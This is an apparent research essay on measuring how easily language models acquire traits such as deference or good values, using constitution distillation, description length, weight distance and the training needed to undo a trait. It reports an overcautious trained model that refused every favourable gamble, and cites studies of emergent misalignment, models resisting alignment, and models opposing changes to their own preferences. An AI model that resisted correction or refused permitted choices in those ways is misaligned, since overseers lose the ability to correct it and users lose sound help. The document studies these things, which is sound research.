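The constitutions for this trait were less simple. Each had eight core first-person statements, several of which qualified the basic rule. The model should accept small risks that are clearly worthwhile, follow a user's attitude to risk when handling that user's money, and adopt a different α if its developers set one. The twelve versions combined three choices: how many worked examples of gambles to include (zero, two or four), whether to use statements of identity or step-by-step procedures, and whether to list values from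 the utility formula.

Each of the four models had one training run per constitution. In each of 500 steps, the model wrote four answers to each of 32 open-ended prompts, such as whether to leave a stable job for one with a 20% pay rise and less security. The teacher, which was given the constitution, then assigned probabilities to the words in those answers, and training moved the model's probabilities towards the teacher's. The main test offered a menu of gambles with listed odds, a format that no training prompt used.

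The table covers one constitution, which has identity statements and the list of values but no worked examples. It shows the percentage of correct choices on the main test, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes. The last column shows the teacher's score.

| Model | Untrained | 1M tokens | 2M | 4M | 8M | 20M | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7 | 21.8 | 32.7 | 38.2 | 67.1 | 85.8 | 87.0 |
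| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8 | 17.3 | 21.0 | 31.2 | 73.7 | 85.2 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.8 | 56.7 | 54.0 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7 | 24.4 | 30.5 | 35.5 | 34.1 | 35.5 | 84.6 |

The late rise was clearest in the larger Gemma model. The smaller one made an early gain with this constitution, but hardly any with some of the other constitutions until after 4 million tokens. Qwen3.5-9B slipped back after its early peak. It reached 50% with less training than either Gemma model, but only the Gemma models reached 80%, which took them between 8 and 20 million tokens.

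These points come from checkpoints, but each checkpoint matches a shorter run stopped at that point, because the learning rate was constant and the prompt order was fixed. We still can't tell from a single run how much chance affected the results.

All four models scored about 85% or more when they could see the constitution, so by the prompting measure they had nearly equal prior knowledge of the trait. They trained on the same written rule, without labellers, yet one reached 85% and another stopped near 35%. Matching the specification for two traits would therefore not guarantee that a difference in dose came from the traits, because a model may follow a description well and still be slow to learn it through training.

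The gap between the model families also depended on the test. Dhoot and colleagues reworded the gambles in four ways, for example by burying the decision in a longer piece of work or asking the model to divide a budget. On these versions, the best Gemma students averaged 77% and 75%, and the best Qwen students scored at least 12 points higher. One possible reason is that the main test came with instructions to think briefly and give only the chosen option, although the constitution required the model to write out its calculation. The reworded tests had no such instructions. When dividing a budget, the Qwen students typically wrote thousands of tokens, while the larger Gemma student typically wrote two tokens.

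#### Wording and worked examples

Averaged over the other choices, identity statements scored 23 percentage points higher than procedures on the larger Gemma model and 4 to 6 points higher on the others. Adding two worked examples lowered the average score on every model, by about 2 points on the Qwen models and 16 on the larger Gemma. Four examples did better than two on the larger Gemma but still worse than none. Making a specification longer therefore doesn't always make it clearer. The examples were all simple choices between a sure sum and a gamble, so they may have emphasized one kind of decision in a constitution meant to cover many.

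#### Direction and degree

The trait required a particular amount of caution, and some models learned to be cautious without learning how much. The researchers tested this with 64 questions where the right answer was to take a favourable gamble, but a model ten times too averse to risk would refuse. The best student of the larger Gemma model refused all 64. When asked to divide a budget, it never put anything into the gamble, though the right share was between 8% and 69%.

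Its teacher had taken the gamble in all 64 cases, so the constitution conveyed the right degree of caution to a model that could read it. Training made the student more cautious than the constitution intended. The excess was smaller in the format of the main test, where the same student still accepted 62% of favourable gambles, down from 82% before training. The smaller Gemma student refused about 40% of the 64 gambles, but so did its teacher, and the student may have copied the mistake. Both Qwen students took nearly all of the 64 gambles.

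Untrained models also took every one of these gambles, because they were not cautious. A test of a trait's strength is therefore informative only when combined with a test of its direction.

Cases close to the boundary may teach a model the degree of a trait better than descriptions do. For comparison, Dhoot and colleagues trained the larger Gemma model on 1,000 worked answers in the test's format, 300 of which had two or more options exactly tied for best. It scored 89% on the main test and 98.5% on favourable gambles. But the same training left Qwen3.8-27B slightly below its untrained score on the main test, so the finding applies only to the Gemma model.

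Even an exact formula leaves other behaviour unspecified. None of the core statements mentioned when a reward arrives, but all four models became more inclined to choose immediate rewards over larger later ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, the share of answers showing this preference rose from 33% to an average of 72%. Training on an unrelated constitution about the keeper of a small-town mineral collection also raised it to 53%, so about half the increase didn't depend on the content about risk.

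### Total cost and learnability

Whether researchers should remove the difficulty of specification from a comparison depends on what they want to know. A developer choosing which trait to train needs to account for the work of specifying it, which includes writing the rule, settling disputes, finding the exceptions and producing enough examples to outweigh the labelling errors. If one trait needs six months of this work and another needs a week, a comparison that leaves it out would be useless for planning.

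For a scientist who wants to know which traits neural networks learn readily, the quality of the specification is a confounder, meaning a separate cause that could produce the same difference in learning speed. A network may learn a trait slowly because the labels are bad, even if the trait itself is easy to learn. Developers could also improve the labels later, and a claim about learnability shouldn't change when they do.

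The same pair of traits can rank differently under the two questions. All the figures in this example are invented:

| | Deference | Good values |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed with nearly perfect labels | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Random labelling errors | 5% | 20% |
| Examples needed with those errors | 2,469 | 3,333 |
| Hours spent agreeing on the rule | 40 | 400 |
| Hours spent labelling, at ten examples an hour | 247 | 333 |
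| Total hours | 287 | 733 |

Good values take 40% fewer examples than the other trait when the labels are nearly perfect, so they are easier to learn. With realistic labels, they take a third more examples and two and a half times as many working hours in total. Both rankings are correct, but a paper that reported only the third row would mix them, because that row includes the labelling errors and leaves out the time spent on the rule.

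The developer's ranking can also change over time. A company can reuse a rule for later models, so 400 hours of discussion spread over ten models adds only 40 hours to each, but it has to repeat the training for every model. The longer a company expects to keep its rule, the more its total effort depends on learnability.

It is hard to remove the difficulty of specification without changing the trait. The obvious method is to keep only the examples on which two labellers agree. If each makes independent random errors at a rate of 20%, this reduces the share of wrong labels to about 6%. But real labellers disagree mostly on hard cases, so the examples left for good values would be easy questions, such as whether to help someone forge a prescription. The dilemmas that make the trait worth having would be gone, and the experiment would measure how quickly models learn a simpler trait.

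Adding errors to the cleaner data is safer. Reversing a random sixth of the deference labels would raise their error rate from 5% to 20%, and researchers could then compare the two traits at equal noise without discarding any cases. This equalises only random errors, because there is no simple way to imitate a shared prejudice. Researchers could also study invented traits, such as the risk formula, and add exceptions one at a time to see how many extra examples each requires. This would help estimate how much of a real gap is due to exceptions.

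### Deference and good values

The four measures rank the two candidate targets differently. The entries below are judgements rather than experimental results.

| | Deference | Good values |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the rule | Short for plain orders | Long |
| Disagreement | Low for plain orders, higher for edge cases | Probably high, and partly moral |
| Exceptions | Few, but contested | Many |
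| Prior knowledge | Some, and partly misleading | Extensive |

The main advantage of deference is that its central requirement is short. Potham and Harms ask a model to accept shutdown, modification or a change of goals without resistance, deception or manipulation. A labeller can check most of this from a transcript. They contrast deference with human values, which they describe as tacit, dependent on context and still changing.

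Potham and Harms's own examples show that a one-sentence rule isn't enough to judge every case. In one story, an agent finds a refrigerator door open, closes it without being asked, and then tells its principal. They count this as properly deferential, because spoiled food can't be restored and the principal can always open the door again. In another, an agent gives away pantry tins it was told to throw out, and they count that as a failure. Both agents saved food, but the second went against an order, while the first had no order and kept its principal's options open. A labeller who knew only that the model should leave decisions to its principal might well have marked both as overstepping. Potham and Harms also plan to test conflicts between several people with a claim to give orders, which a one-sentence rule doesn't settle.

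A model's prior knowledge helps less than one might expect in training it to defer. Potham and Harms warn that language models connect the word "corrigibility" with ethical reasoning and with balancing the interests of many parties, neither of which they want. To avoid these associations, they coined the word "anapartistic", which they then had to explain at length. A model's existing preferences could also make this training harder. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between hypothetical outcomes and found that larger models were more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. They add that this doesn't show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

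A model has many more concepts to draw on when it learns good values. A developer doesn't have to define cruelty or gratitude for a model that has processed millions of descriptions of both, and many exceptions to a moral rule follow from ideas the model already has. A long rule could therefore take fewer examples to teach than its length suggests, because training only has to pick out an existing concept.

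However, a model can know about good values without acting on them. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though they note that the model may deny this when asked directly. They also found that more capable models had preferences more similar to each other's, which they attribute to overlapping training data. If so, developers at different companies may begin with the same undesirable preferences, and some of the training in good values would go towards reversing them. A prompting test could miss the need for this extra training, because a model that can apply the principle of equal worth when reminded of it may not do so otherwise.

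Deference is therefore probably easier to specify as long as most cases are plain orders, while good values may be easier to learn from clean labels. A developer could measure how much the edge cases matter by training one set of models on plain orders alone and another on plain orders with a growing number of edge cases, then giving both sets the same test of edge cases. The number of extra examples needed to pass the test would be the amount of training the exceptions add. The developer could estimate the amount added by moral dilemmas in the same way.

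## Can ease of training be measured without counting examples?

Researchers can measure ease of training in at least three ways besides counting examples. They can add up how badly the model predicts each training answer before learning from it, measure how far its weights move, or measure how much later training it takes to remove the trait. A count gives a one-line refusal the same weight as a page of moral reasoning, and it doesn't show how much the model had to change or how long the change will last. With any of these measures, a comparison of two traits still depends on the prompts the researchers choose.

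### Description length

The first measure comes from data compression. Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a model and the same list of prompts, but only the sender has the answers. If the model gives an answer probability p, the sender can transmit it in about −log₂ p bits, so a likely answer takes few bits and a surprising one takes many. After each answer, both of them train their copies on it in exactly the same way. The total for the whole dataset is its description length,

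L = Σ −log₂ p(y_t | x_t, earlier examples),

where x_t is the t-th prompt and y_t its answer. The sender never transmits the trained model, because the receiver has built the same one by the end. In practice nobody sends anything, and a researcher only has to record the loss on each example just before the model trains on it.

In an invented case, a model learns to accept correction from five examples with one-word answers.

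| Example | Probability of the right answer before training on it | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

The description length is 6.64 bits. On a graph of loss against examples, each loss is a bar one example wide, so the sum of the losses is the area under the curve. If a model learns a trait quickly, the curve drops early and the area is small.

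Part of that area does not come from learning. If the trained model still needs 0.32 bits for each new answer, five answers would take 1.61 bits even after it had finished learning. Subtracting those 1.61 bits leaves 5.03 bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines this remainder using the trained model's loss on held-out examples, and developers can calculate it from training logs and a test set.

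#### Equal accuracy, unequal effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, applied the measure to small classifiers trained to predict a word's part of speech from the internal signals of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave each distinct word a random tag, which a classifier could only memorise. With signals from ELMo's lowest layer, the classifier was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the random tags had a description length of 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones. Across ten classifier designs, accuracy gave the wrong result in eight and description length in none.

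A model could score 95% on a test for each of two traits after learning a simple rule for one and memorising many separate cases for the other. The traits' description lengths would probably differ despite the equal scores.

However, the total depends on the size of the dataset, and Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, showed that changing the size can reverse a ranking of representations. They compared several representations of images of handwritten digits, including one from a network trained to compress the digits and another from a network trained on unrelated photographs. With 60 images, the first had the shorter description length (94 nats against 123), but with about 32,000 images, the second did (2,165 against 4,898). Classifiers using the first representation learned quickly but levelled off at a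 higher loss. A similar reversal occurred among the layers of ELMo when the dataset grew from 461 examples to 474,838.

Whitney and colleagues remove the measure's dependence on dataset size by choosing a target loss and adding up only the loss above it. With a target of 0.1, the representation from photographs needed 261 nats and 3,395 images. The other representation had not reached the target after all 32,000 images, so its result was only a lower bound. The ranking can still depend on the chosen target, as it does with dose-response curves.

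#### What remains in the bits

Excess description length leaves out part of the difficulty of specifying a disposition. Suppose labellers make random errors on 5% of yes-or-no answers about deference and 20% of those about good values. Even a perfect learner can't predict these errors, so 1,000 labels need at least 286 bits for deference and 722 for good values. The raw description length would make good values look about 435 bits harder to learn even if the two were equally easy. Subtracting the trained model's loss removes most of this gap, because that loss includes the same unpredictable errors. Donoway and colleagues explain that completely random labels have an excess close to zero, since learning them doesn't help the model predict new ones.

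Labelling errors also slow learning, and the excess includes this effect. Mistakes that labellers share are more misleading. If labellers approve of praise for every essay, a model can predict their labels easily, so the wrong rule will have a short description. Rare exceptions contribute little to the average loss and so barely affect the total, even when they are the cases a developer cares about most.

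A more basic limitation is that description length measures how well a model predicts supplied answers, not how it behaves when it writes its own. In a 200-token reply to an order to stop, perhaps five tokens determine whether the assistant stops now or finishes the job first, and most of the bits encode the wording of the rest. A model can therefore reduce its loss considerably by learning the usual phrases. Donoway and colleagues distinguish this early learning of format from the learning of a capability. During training, the model also predicts each token from the correct beginning of the answer, whereas in use it continues from what it has already written. One-word answers would reduce these problems, but the experiment would then measure what the model says it would do.

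Differences in prompts also affect description length. A set of near-identical corrections will usually have a shorter description length than a varied set of moral dilemmas, whatever traits they teach. The starting model matters too, because a model that already has much of a trait begins with a low loss. Two description lengths are comparable only if they come from the same starting model and training method, preferably with each averaged over several orderings of the examples.

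### How far the weights have to move

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats the excess as an estimate of how many bits it takes to describe the trained model, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that a closely related quantity is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. A more direct approach is to measure the distance between the weights before and after training, usually with the norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If three weights change by 2, 3 and 6, the norm is √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7. If a small movement is enough to produce a trait, the starting model was in this sense already close to having it.

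This measure is most informative when two solutions fit the same data. A model trained on bad medical advice could fit its training answers by learning to give bad advice only about medicine, or by becoming harmful in general, as in emergent misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared a narrow and a general solution in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). They found the general one much easier to achieve by measures of both efficiency and stability, according to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026).

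To test efficiency, researchers can scale the two weight changes to the same norm and see which gives the lower training loss. To test stability, they can add small random changes to the weights and see which solution's loss rises less. Both tests require a narrow solution, which ordinary fine-tuning tends not to produce. Researchers can force one by penalising KL divergence from the original model's answers on other subjects. Zhang and colleagues relate Soligo and colleagues' findings on such penalties to a broader explanation, that models generalise too widely when the training data don't indicate where to stop.

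Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrower solution without a penalty. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping that one run would learn the advice as well as the others but behave better elsewhere. On 24 questions about harm, a run with a lower training loss beat one with a higher loss by up to 15.7 points out of 100. On the full set of 320 questions, the largest such advantage was 2.1 points. Most of the apparent success was therefore noise, and changing the schedule did not produce a narrow solution.

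Comparing two solutions to one dataset rules out any difference in prompts or labels. But this only shows which solution a model tends to learn from the same examples, and comparing deference with good values normally involves two datasets. Differences between those datasets in answer length, prompt variety and label errors would all affect how far the weights move.

Researchers could make the comparison fairer by training on cases where both traits lead to the same action, such as an agent that stops a harmful job when its supervisor tells it to. A model could learn from these cases either to obey the supervisor or to avoid harm. To find out which it had learned, researchers would need further prompts where the traits lead to different actions, and their choice of prompts could still favour one trait. Even so, starting from the same examples would be an improvement on using two unrelated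 datasets.

The starting point would still be a confounder, because the distance is measured from a particular set of weights. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o before any harmful fine-tuning, so general misconduct may be a short distance away only because pretraining had already supplied most of it. The distance also depends on how the weights are arranged. In many networks, doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next changes the distance but none of the model's answers. Both traits therefore need to be trained with the same fine-tuning method, and even then the distance is only a rough measure of how much the model has changed.

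### How much training undoes the trait

The undoing dose is the amount of later training that removes a stated share of the gain, such as half. It depends on whether the later training uses examples that directly oppose the trait or ordinary material with no obvious connection to it.

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster once training on the opposite kind began. The decline later slowed. Ji and colleagues report that these models also ended up with worse scores than models given fewer safe or positive examples, which their higher starting scores alone would not explain.

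They call this elasticity, a tendency to return to the behaviour learned in pretraining. They theorise that further training disturbs what a model learned from a small dataset much more than what it learned from a large one, and there is far more pretraining data than alignment data. Their proof assumes that the data follows a particular statistical distribution, which they have not checked. In their experiments, larger models and models with more pretraining fell faster at first, as the theory predicts.

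They also tested whether it is easier to train a model back to an earlier stage than forward to a later one. They saved models at three stages of fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. Training backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were very small (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). Loss on another model's answers also has the same weakness as description length, because it partly measures how predictable the wording is.

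#### When the later training isn't hostile

An instilled trait can fade when developers go on to train the model for something else, which is a more common risk than deliberate training against the trait. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied this in *Helpfulness Hurts*, using a model with 8 billion parameters that had trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They trained copies of it further on general helpfulness or on coding, then asked the copies 30 questions in English that tested concern for animals.

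| Later training | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.2% |
| Coding, supervised | 5,000 | 65.2% |
| Helpfulness, supervised | 5,000 | 35.7% |
| Coding, reinforcement learning | 1,500 | 30.3% |
| Helpfulness, reinforcement learning | 1,500 | 15.4% |

Supervised training on helpfulness reduced the score by about 25 points. Supervised training on coding raised it slightly, but that could be chance. Reinforcement learning lowered the score with both kinds of data, so coding didn't always preserve the trait. Seawell and colleagues attribute the larger falls to reinforcement learning's greater sample efficiency. But those runs used batches of 4, against 16 for supervised training, so they probably made more weight updates despite having fewer examples. The two reinforcement-learning runs also used different reward models, so the difference between their results may not be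 due to the subject of the data.

The fall after helpfulness training may not be specific to compassion. The score on the test's control questions also fell, from 56% to 22%, and 2 of 20 sampled answers from that model were garbled. The helpfulness data had known quality problems, which might have damaged the model more generally. Training on a third kind of data, such as mathematics, would help show whether helpfulness training is unusually harmful or coding training unusually safe. The paper's results on broader moral reasoning are harder to use because the gap between the two supervised models on English questions is 25.5 points in one evaluation and 2.8 in another.

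#### Reporting both doses

How easily a model learns a trait and how well the trait lasts are separate properties. The first depends on the examples that teach the trait, while the second also depends on what the model learns next. For instance, a few examples may be enough to bring back an old habit of refusing, and a short run of different training may suppress it again. Ji and colleagues' results suggest that adding more examples of the same kind won't necessarily make a trait last. Changing the kind of material might, as adding documents seems to have done in de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment.

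A study could report both properties by crossing the two doses, as Ji and colleagues did. With four instilling doses and five undoing doses, this takes 24 training runs for each trait before any repeats with new seeds. A smaller study would train both traits to the same level, say 80%, and then continue with increasing amounts of the same later data. The researchers should also give the later training to a comparison model without the trait, since its score may change too. Suppose (the figures are invented) that training raises a trait from 20% to 80%, and 1,000 coding examples then reduce it to 50%. If the same coding examples raise the comparison model from 20% to 30%, the trained model's advantage has fallen from 60 points to 20, a loss of two thirds. Measuring against the original 20% instead would put the loss at half.

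The same later data may also affect the two traits differently. Ordinary chat rarely includes an order to shut down but often calls for judgement about what is good for someone, so training on it might alter the model's values and leave its deference alone. Opposing data is also harder to specify for values than for deference, because disobeying an order is easy to define and there are many ways to have bad values. The starting model also affects the result, because a trait close to the model's pretrained behaviour has less room to revert. Researchers could depend less on one choice of data by measuring the dose that undoes the trait separately for chat, coding and agent tasks, and reporting all three beside the dose that instilled it.
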